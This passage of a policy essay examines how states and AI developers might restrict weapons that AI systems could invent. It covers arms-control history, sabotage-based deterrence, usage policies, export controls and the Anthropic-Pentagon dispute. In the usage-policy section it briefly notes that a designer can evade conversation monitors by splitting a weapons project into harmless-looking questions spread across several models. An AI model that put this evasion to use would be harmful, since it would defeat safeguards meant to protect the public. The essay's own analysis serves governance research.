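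Finally, a confident leader has more reason to refuse a broad ban than a narrow one. With an 80% chance of winning the race for one weapon, a cautious A might sign a ban on it to insure itself against the 20% chance of losing. Over ten separate races with the same odds, its luck would even out, and it would win six or more about 97% of the time. A leader therefore has the most reason to refuse the bans that best cover unforeseen inventions. This result fits Canfil's expectation that states confident of staying ahead prefer narrow rules.

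### What made past arms control succeed

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed past attempts at arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They began with lists that two legal scholars had drawn from history. Sean Watts had six criteria for whether a weapon lends itself to regulation, including how effective it is, how widely armies have deployed it, and whether military hospitals can treat the wounds it causes. Rebecca Crootof had eight factors that influence bans, including unnecessary suffering, public campaigns, and which countries sign. Both scholars thought a weapon's effectiveness was arguably the most important factor.

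Scharre and Lamberth compared these lists with cases from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and grouped the main factors into desirability and feasibility. A ban's desirability depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and disruption of the political order. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on clear limits, obey them and check one another's compliance, and on how many states must take part. A ban is most likely to succeed when both are high.

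They illustrate desirability by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, but states that have them keep them because nothing else serves the same purpose. Chemical weapons have some value too, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, but for most states this value has not outweighed the suffering and the fear of retaliation.

The table applies their criteria, and the influence of earlier bans, which they also discuss, to a weapon that does not exist yet.

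| Criterion | What helps a ban | A weapon not yet invented |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon offers little that others do not | Unknown, though a leader may expect it to be high |
| Horribleness | People see the weapon as cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising | Unknown until somebody tests or uses it |
| Clarity | A simple line, such as "no gas" | Poor, unless the ban describes a purpose or an effect |
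| Ability to comply | Armed forces can obey without giving up something they rely on | Good, since no army relies on the weapon |
| Ability to verify | Each state can tell whether the others obey | Poor while the weapon is only a design |
| States needed | A few | A few at first, and more as capable AI systems spread |
| Earlier bans | States have already banned something similar | Good for a new poison, poor for a new physical effect |

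Of the four test cases, the unlisted chemical is the strongest candidate for a ban, since states have condemned poison for centuries. The drone swarm is a weaker candidate because it has high military value and many countries could build one. The new-effect device is hard to judge because its military value and horribleness, the two criteria that decide whether states want a ban, are unclear.

Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's novelty can make it easier to ban, because armed forces do not yet depend on it and no officials are defending it. But novelty can also make a ban harder, because nobody knows how useful or how terrible the weapon will be, as was true of poison gas and nuclear weapons before armies used them. They think preventive bans are more likely to last if they are based on a weapon's intended purpose, as the blinding laser protocol is, rather than on technical details that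 may change.

Their criteria summarize informed judgment, and nobody has tested them as a forecasting tool. People who know that a ban survived may easily conclude that the weapon was never very useful. In most of the cases, states also at least attempted some restraint, so the cases reveal little about weapons that no government ever proposed to limit.

Inventing a weapon can remove the fear of retaliation. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. States mostly kept to the rules because they expected retaliation in kind. A state that is alone in having a new weapon doesn't face that threat. It might still hold back if it expected rivals to catch up within a year or two, so a short lead would favour restraint much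 more than a long one.

### The Hague declarations of 1899

States have agreed to give up weapons that they had barely seen and whose effects in war were not yet known. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments adopted declarations against dropping explosives from balloons and against projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas.

The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer and historian, would not support the gas declaration. He argued that nobody had used such a shell in practice or tested it properly, so the delegates would be voting without knowing whether it was decisive or caused needless injury. This is close to the leader's argument, but Mahan refused without claiming that the United States was ahead in gas weapons.

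Most major powers accepted the gas declaration, but it failed because of a loophole. As CNAS points out, it did not cover gas released from canisters, which Germany used early in the First World War.

The balloon declaration was limited to five years at the suggestion of another American delegate, who thought better aircraft might one day make bombing precise. By the time it came up for renewal in 1907, airships had improved a great deal, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. These states had accepted a temporary ban while the weapon looked unpromising, but declined to extend it once the weapon looked useful.

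That history partly supports both arguments. States were more willing to give up aerial bombing before they knew its value, as the equal-chances argument predicts. But they insisted on an early way out, which suggests that they were never willing to give up an unknown weapon for good. A temporary ban might be the most a leading state would accept today, but it would come up for renewal just as that state was learning what it had given up.

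### The climate in 2026

Governments are leaving more arms agreements than they are making. New START has lapsed, the non-proliferation review failed, and the landmine convention has lost members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention, although under the convention a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the fighting ends.

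These governments knew what landmines do to civilians, and the convention had stigmatised the weapon for a quarter of a century. They still decided that they needed it against a neighbour that had not joined the ban. The option to leave within six months might make a government more willing to accept a broad ban, because signing would be less risky. It would also make every other party's promise less reliable, particularly if a decisive weapon could be ready within that time.

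The leaders of the United States, China and Russia held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement on arms. China, with over 600 warheads, wants the other two to make substantial cuts first, since each has more than 5,000. President Trump's remark that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them" is a fair summary of the case for banning a weapon early. China's position also shows that a state that is behind can resist limits it thinks would preserve the leading states' advantage.

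The United States and China have made a little more progress on AI. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying the work had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He described a direct channel for warning the other side about serious AI incidents, and exchanges on how to test advanced models before release.

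After the Shenzhen meetings, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. No joint text settles which account is right. At the same gathering, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain.

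In the two-state example, the dialogue addresses the shared loss of 4 points but not the prize of 10. An AI system that attacks a hospital by accident is bad for everyone, so rivals can discuss that risk without conceding anything. Neither government has offered to give up weapons that its AI systems might invent.

Each side's view of the race probably makes such an offer less likely. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He suggested that the September agreement might already be near the limit of what relations allow. If he is right, the United States expects to win and China does not accept that it will lose, the combination most likely to prevent a bargain.

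### Doubts about arms control for AI

Some critics go further and doubt that arms control for AI is worth pursuing. When Shulman (2009) wrote *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, some commentators already expected competition between jurisdictions to defeat rules meant to slow AI, and they pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. He set out to examine how far the comparison holds.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so checking compliance would mean examining both military and economic secrets. They propose instead a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, with commercial rewards for the firms that join. A cartel is more feasible than a treaty because it needs fewer members. Its members would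 also be the states most likely to invent a new weapon, and making their military systems recognisable would not oblige them to give up anything those systems produced.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) supports arms control but lists several objections to it. Inspections can expose a country's weaknesses to an enemy. Limits on arms may make war more likely if they upset a balance of power that was keeping the peace. Some critics consider arms control futile because a treaty does not change the conflicting interests that lead states to arm.

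The objection about conflicting interests would also rule out agreements that states have actually made. The United States and the Soviet Union had deeply opposed interests but still limited several kinds of weapon, because both also wanted to avoid a ruinous arms race or a war. The concern about the balance of power is more serious for a ban on inventions. A weaker state may be counting on a technical surprise to make up for a smaller army, and a ban could leave it permanently behind. It might therefore refuse whether or not it leads in AI.

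### Deterrence by sabotage

If the leading states won't sign, their rivals might restrain them by threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might invent weapons that put every rival at its mercy. Their examples include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure and a system for finding hidden nuclear submarines, and they also allow for "unknown unknowns".

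On this reasoning, a state that races for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they will try to stop it. They can begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the AI system's training, then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Since data centres are large and difficult to protect, a government should expect its project to fail if it alarms others enough, and so it holds back.

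Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid. They think that without verification each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on, so a treaty would be "toothless".

Threatening sabotage has a clear advantage over banning weapons: nobody has to describe the inventions in advance, because the threat applies to the AI project that would produce them. The threat could also make a treaty more attractive. In the two-state example, if B's threats cut A's chance of being first from 80% to 60%, A's expected result without a ban would fall from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 2.

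The main objection is that the threat depends on governments judging one another's projects correctly. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses attacks on AI projects in general and stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about a rival's technology, even if those beliefs are wrong. A government that mistakenly thought its rival was close to a decisive weapon might attack a harmless data centre. He also notes that victims may be unable to tell who carried out a covert attack. This makes sabotage more tempting, because the attacker may escape punishment, and the victim more likely to retaliate against the wrong country. A missile launch is hard to confuse with a software fault, so nuclear deterrence had clearer signals.

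The threat also does not suit many of the weapons in question. It is aimed at a bid for superintelligence, which requires an enormous and visible project. A ministry might design the unlisted chemical with a much smaller AI system, and no rival would bomb a data centre over that even if it found out. Sabotage can also delay the next invention, but it does not eliminate a design that engineers have already copied elsewhere.

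Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of misjudgment. They want states to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that governments need not rely on spies to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Rivals would have to negotiate rules and ways of checking them, so deterrence would still need some of the cooperation it was meant to replace.

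## Limiting what AI systems may do in weapons design

Sabotage targets the AI system, so nobody has to describe the weapons the system might invent. A law could have the same advantage if it restricted the means of inventing weapons instead of banning each invention. For example, states could adopt a rule such as "no one may use an AI system to design weapons".

Nuclear test bans already work a little like limits on what AI systems may do in weapons design. They forbid a step that the designers of a new warhead would normally want to take, rather than listing warheads, so they apply even to designs nobody has thought of. But designers can adapt to such bans. The Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal, and the main nuclear powers moved their testing underground.

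A rule limiting the use of AI in weapons design would not prohibit the weapons themselves. If human researchers or a state outside the agreement discovered a new way to injure people, armies could use it unless another rule prohibited it. The main benefit would be that negotiators had more time to deal with each invention, because weapons research without AI would slow towards its old pace.

Such a rule could apply at five points.

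| Point of control | What it restricts | Who would enforce it | Test cases it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data that would teach a model to make agents more harmful | Research funders, data holders and developers | The self-replicating agent if it is an organism; the unlisted chemical, at a high cost to medicine |
| The model's answers | Help with designing weapons | Developers | All four on paper; mainly the chemical and the organism in practice |
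| Access | Who may use the most capable models and tools | Developers, or a licensing authority | The chemical and the organism, if the designer is an outsider |
| Automated laboratories | Which experiments customers may order | Laboratory operators and their suppliers | The chemical and the organism |
| State weapons programmes | What a ministry may ask an AI system to design | The state itself, or other parties to a treaty | All four, if states agree |

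### Withholding data

Bajema and Zarka (2025) used a survey and a workshop of experts to study how AI might affect weapons of mass destruction, working for a US Defense Department agency. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, they argue that today's AI can directly change a step in weapons development only if somebody has turned that step into data or automated it. Biotechnology companies, for example, already store pathogen genomes as files. They add that the quality of the data usually matters more for accurate predictions than the algorithm does.

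Withholding training data may weaken a model where it would be most dangerous. A proposal published in the journal *Science* in early 2026 would sort biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open, and controls would apply to the small share that shows what makes dangerous pathogens more harmful. Some developers already withhold data voluntarily. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the model further, so the omission is more likely to delay a skilled team than to stop it.

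Withholding data works less well against the other weapons. Chemists use toxicity data to keep drugs and pesticides safe, so withholding it from AI systems would make those products riskier. A drone swarm needs only ordinary engineering knowledge. For the new-effect device, nobody could say which data to withhold.

### What users may ask a model to do

Developers already restrict their models' answers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from designing weapons or other systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". It separately bans arming drones and altering biological or chemical agents to make them deadlier, more persistent or harder to detect. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban weapons development in general, "including conventional weapons".

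What this wording covers depends largely on purpose, so it works like a general purpose criterion for design. All four test cases fall under Anthropic's text, including the new-effect device, because its designers intend it to be destructive. No arms treaty covers as much. A company can adopt such broad wording because it gives up only some customers, while a government that agreed to the same wording would give up its arms industry.

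The penalty is correspondingly light. A user who breaks the policy may get a warning or lose their account, and can then try another company's model.

Enforcement depends on software that monitors conversations and blocks some answers. Because dangerous requests are rare, even accurate software can flag mostly harmless conversations. Suppose a developer handles 10 million scientific conversations a day, of which 100 are attempts to design a weapon. If the software catches 99% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, it will flag 99 attempts and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Human reviewers would find about one real attempt in every hundred flagged conversations.

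Those numbers hold only if the software can recognize what is dangerous. Developers can train it on known poisons and pathogens, and this helps it recognize a new nerve agent that resembles the old ones. But they have no examples of an undiscovered physical effect. A question about a puzzling laboratory measurement looks like ordinary physics, and nobody may have seen a military use for the answer yet. A careful designer can also split a project into harmless-looking questions and put them to several models.

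### Vetted users and capability thresholds

Developers can also decide who gets which abilities. Anthropic lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser safeguards. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* recommends managed access for biological design tools, which are specialised models that propose new proteins or genes. It also recommends building screening into the tools.

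Vetting helps most against strangers with no good reason to ask, and less against trained scientists with respectable employers, who are also the people most able to turn a design into a weapon. A government could get its weapons scientists past vetting by enrolling them through a civilian institute.

Safety frameworks determine when a developer has to take such measures. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describe thresholds, including ones for chemical and biological weapons, that "map to required security and deployment mitigations". A developer whose model reaches a threshold has to protect it better against theft and misuse, but may still sell it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and also during development for models at its "Critical" level. In biology, the Critical level includes models that could enable an expert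 to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so this part of the framework deals directly with invention.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies made what TIME describes as public commitments to limit chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks. Under the Seoul text, a company should not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its own thresholds.

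If safeguards start only when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous ability, late testing delays them. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that testing lags behind what the models can do. Measuring how much a model adds is especially hard in biology, because the data are uncertain, results vary between environments, and much laboratory skill is tacit. Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons.

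### Screening experiments

The inventor of a chemical or biological agent still has to make it, and an automated laboratory could do much of that work. Shaw and colleagues are concerned about AI combined with cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Operators could check who their customers are, keep records and refuse some experiments, and a government could make these measures a condition of a licence.

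Many companies that make DNA to order already screen orders against the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. Suppliers improved the software before the researchers published, though some designs still got through. The designs existed only on computers, and nobody established whether they would have worked as toxins.

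Screening orders has the same weakness as a list of banned chemicals, although suppliers can update software much faster than governments can amend a treaty. It would have little effect on a drone factory. An operator might unknowingly run the experiment that revealed a new physical effect, because nothing about the order would look suspicious. A state with its own laboratories would not need to place an order.

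### Laws on AI and the weapons they name

Developers' policies are binding only as contracts, but some laws now require large developers to manage weapons risks. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for violations, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its signatories promise to assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

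California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still decides most of what its framework promises. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help in creating the same four types of weapon, if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

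The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle check whether a company follows its own weapons rules, but no court could enforce the accord.

The European and Californian texts name the weapon types that the UN listed in 1948 but omit the UN's clause on future weapons of comparable effect. That part of both texts would cover AI help with the unlisted chemical and the self-replicating organism, but not with a drone swarm that carries explosives or with the new-effect device. The developers' own policies are broader than the law but much easier to change.

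### Rules for defence ministries

The military exemptions cover the organisations with the most money and the clearest reason to invent weapons. A treaty could restrict state weapons programmes in several ways. The strictest would ban any use of AI in weapons design. This would cover all four test cases, but it would also prevent a ministry from using AI to make a shell casing safer to store, and few armed forces would accept that.

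A narrower treaty might let AI improve existing weapons but forbid using it to search for new ways of causing harm. This would cover a device that causes harm in a new way, but not a drone swarm that combines known parts. States would also have to agree on what counts as a new way of causing harm, a difficulty that regulating the means of invention was supposed to avoid.

A third approach would let AI systems propose designs but require people to choose the goals and approve each step before the next one begins. This would not prohibit any weapon, but it would slow research enough for officials to follow it and give legal reviewers a fixed point at which to examine a design. However, a ministry could meet the requirement without meaningful review by having tired officials approve thousands of designs a day.

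### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until states agree on something of this kind, the limits on military customers depend mostly on contracts. Anthropic's usage policy lets the company write special terms for governments if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. Its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow, but keeps the ban on designing or using weapons. OpenAI requires approval for national security uses and may grant exceptions case by case. It also requires human judgment in decisions to use force, which limits how soldiers use weapons but not what engineers design.

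A 2026 dispute tested how much such terms can achieve. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use any technology it buys for every lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Their contract was worth up to $200 million. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their military work.

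Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to impose it. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Days before it imposed the label, the Pentagon had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

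In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. According to a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

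The judges did not question the company's motives. They wrote that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

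The majority's reasoning would also apply to a model that refused to design a weapon, although neither of the disputed uses was weapons design. If the ruling stands, a company that builds in such a refusal may lose its military customers and their contractors to a more compliant competitor. Lin also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models installed in national security systems. Once a model is running there, the company has to rely on its contract and the refusals it trained into the model.

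A law that bound every supplier would remove the competitive penalty, since the ministry could not turn to a more willing company. But the same government that wants the weapons would have to enact the law, and the ministry might still train its own model or copy one that someone had released.

### The Asilomar process

The informal process that began in California in April 2026 is an attempt to reach agreement before that happens. It takes its name from Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genes from different organisms. They agreed on precautions, and the US government soon turned these into conditions for research funding. The 1975 organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, whereas the new process, organised by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is mainly about weapons.

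Shaw and colleagues write that restraint becomes much harder once developers have released a capability, nuclear planners have adopted it, or biologists have built it into their laboratories. They also think AI developers, governments and weapons experts each see only part of the danger and have no standing forum for comparing what they know.

Developers are usually the first to notice a new capability, but they may not know what it means for a weapons programme. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and outside experts should decide together which capabilities need scrutiny or limits. Several companies have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Herzog and colleagues observe that the industry has often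 not restricted models that make money.

The conference secretariat, not the participants as a body, adopted seven principles, which appear in full in Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*:

1. AI must protect human survival, by strengthening the barriers against the use of nuclear and biological weapons.
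2. People must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. The governance of AI must strengthen non-proliferation and stability between nuclear powers.
4. Developers must assess emerging capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
5. AI used to monitor compliance must meet existing standards of evidence and accountability.
6. Governance must include all parts of the world, and limits on access should come with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting such weapons.
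7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The fourth principle comes closest to a rule on invention, but it is addressed to companies. None of the seven explicitly bars governments from using AI in their own weapons laboratories, even though Shaw and colleagues warn that purpose-built AI might help nuclear-armed states design more sophisticated warheads. The principles cover only nuclear and biological dangers, so they would apply to the self-replicating organism but not to the drone swarm or the new-effect device. The organisers chose this narrow scope because they think nuclear and biological weapons are overlooked in broader meetings about AI.

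Several leading companies and some governments have agreed that the process is needed. The second conference, a partnership with the UN's disarmament research institute, will need to attract companies and investors who do not yet think the subject concerns them.

### Medicine, defence and reluctant governments

Scientific ability is useful for both good and bad purposes, and a rule on AI cannot easily separate them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* compares AI to a larger supply of physics PhDs. More physicists also make it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review of protein design, finds great promise and serious biosecurity concerns in the same tools.

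The comparison with physicists leaves room for restrictions on AI. Governments let anyone study physics but restrict what physicists do afterwards, through secrecy laws, export controls and criminal bans on making certain weapons. A rule on AI could likewise leave general ability alone and restrict its use in weapons design. CNAS (2022) similarly considers a complete ban on military AI infeasible but limits on particular uses possible. This approach works well when somebody asks a model to make a poison deadlier, but badly for a device based on a new effect, because the research that leads to it may have no military purpose until the end.

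Defensive research raises a harder problem. A vaccine developer may need to predict how a pathogen could change, and a team designing detectors for new poisons has to consider what those poisons might be. If AI systems refused all such work, honest defenders would lose a tool that an attacker with an unrestricted model would still have. The usual answer is to allow this work only for vetted users. The chemical and biological conventions similarly permit protective work in suitable quantities, but a limit on quantity does little to restrict designs. The Soviet Union also hid much of its illegal biological programme behind civilian research. A defensive exemption would therefore need its own restrictions. For example, it could let researchers predict a threat but not optimise it, and require that someone outside the project can read the records.

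States might also refuse to restrict their own laboratories. They have already accepted such restrictions for weapons made from unlisted chemicals or self-replicating organisms, which parties to the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions may not develop by any method. A ban on using AI to develop them would therefore place no new limits on a party that complies, and would mainly help outsiders identify a breach. States have made no such promise about drones or weapons based on unknown physical effects. For those weapons, the state with the best AI would object to a general rule against AI in weapons design because it would give up the most.

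Such a state might still accept measures that stop short of a limit. Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without restricting anyone's weapons. Two rivals could tell each other which kinds of weapons research they have automated, or promise that a person will approve every search for a new weapon. Neither would have to reveal a design, but each would have to take the other's word for what its AI systems were doing.

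## Weapon designs and design tools that travel as files

A rule on how a ministry or company may use its AI systems binds only that ministry or company, so it achieves much less if a finished design, or the model that produced it, reaches anyone else. The design, the model and the data behind them are all computer files. Export lawyers use the term "intangible transfer" for passing on weapons knowledge as speech, data or software, without physical goods.

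A design lets the recipient try to build one weapon. The data behind it, such as test measurements and records of failed attempts, let the recipient correct the design or train a model. A copy of the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, lets the recipient generate more designs, including ones that avoid whatever rule states adopted against the first. If the formula for the unlisted chemical leaked, governments could add that chemical to a list, but if the model leaked, they would have to keep adding chemicals indefinitely.

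Files are much harder to control than materials. Nuclear controls work partly because weapons-grade material is scarce and any that is stolen will be missing from the inventory. A file costs almost nothing to copy, and the owner still has the original, so a theft may go unnoticed. If everyone who had a file sent one copy a day to someone new, more than a million people would have it within three weeks. It would then be impossible to recall, because nobody would know where all the copies were. Controls on files therefore have to work before the first release.

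### How export controls treat knowledge

Export controls require a government licence before certain items leave a country, and they already cover knowledge. The US State Department controls weapons and the technical data needed to make them. Under *§ 120.33 Technical data* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, this data includes blueprints, plans and instructions, as well as software directly related to defence articles. It doesn't include principles that schools and universities commonly teach. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items.

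Sending a controlled file abroad is an export, just as shipping a physical item is. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Stanford's *Deemed Export* (2021), a guide for university researchers, explains that a release can happen when a foreign person reads a blueprint, hears an explanation or learns a technique under an expert's guidance.

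These rules can cover an invention much faster than a treaty. The State Department's list of weapons ends with a category for articles it does not name elsewhere, and officials can put a new weapon there until they amend the list. Commerce has a similar temporary category, which it used in 2020 to control AI software for analysing geographic images. Officials could put the new-effect device under control soon after learning of it, without any other country's consent. But a licence only restricts transfers, so the government could keep developing the device and share it with allies.

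The biggest gap is the deliberate exemption in Commerce's rules for unclassified technology that has been "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. According to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting it on a public website is enough, and so is sending a manuscript to a journal with the intention that it will appear. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024) also exempts fundamental research that is intended for publication. A company may therefore need a licence to email a file to one foreign customer but not to post the same file on a public website.

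The European Union's 2021 regulation also treats electronic transmission abroad as an export, and it exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. It has no general deemed-export rule, though it can require permission for technical help with weapons of mass destruction, even if the recipient is only visiting the EU. Another clause covers unlisted items if the exporter knows, or officials warn, that they are meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This clause works much like the general purpose criterion and would cover a design for the unlisted chemical. The corresponding clause for other military uses applies mainly to countries under an arms embargo, so it would often miss the drone swarm and the new-effect device.

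### The 3D-printed gun

In 2013 Cody Wilson, the founder of the Texas company Defense Distributed, fired a pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed parts and posted the design online. The State Department told the company to take the files down because it considered posting them an export, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. After years of litigation, control of such files passed to the Commerce Department on 26 May 2021 (BIS, 2021).

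Several states had warned that this move "would effectively deregulate" the files because published information is exempt, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, an analysis by the gun control group Everytown. Commerce had written an exception that keeps a file posted online under control if it is ready to insert into a printer or machine tool that will make a firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Defense Distributed responded by offering its design files to everyone and its machine-ready files only to US persons, the libertarian magazine Reason reported. Ordinary software can turn many design files into machine-ready ones, so the exception adds only a small obstacle.

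In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a licensed or registered manufacturer, digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm or its parts. The law defines the prohibited files by what they can do, so it covers guns that nobody has designed yet. Defense Distributed argued that the law was too vague, but a federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) treats a file's ability to program a printer to make a gun as a question of fact that courts can answer. The ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate designs in advance. But the legislators could rely on the familiar word "firearm", and no such word exists for a weapon based on an unknown effect.

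The company mainly argued that computer code is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Krause held that code counts as speech only where its use communicates ideas. She noted that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a right to rob a bank. She told courts to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, calls this five-factor test a significant contribution to the law.

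The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had not described its files in enough detail. The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The justices had not announced a decision on the request by early December.

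Because of the New Jersey law, the company now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to people in the state who lack a federal firearms licence, but it can do nothing about the copies that others have held since 2013. Keeping files off prominent websites may still discourage casual users, so *Reason* goes too far in concluding that nobody can suppress the files and that trying to do so only lets the government harass particular parties. This benefit is modest for pistols and would be worth much less for the self-replicating agent, because a single determined recipient could be enough to cause a disaster.

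### The influenza papers

The American government dealt with the gun files after their release, but in the influenza dispute officials had a chance to act before publication. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. That December, an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers then suspended such experiments for about a year.

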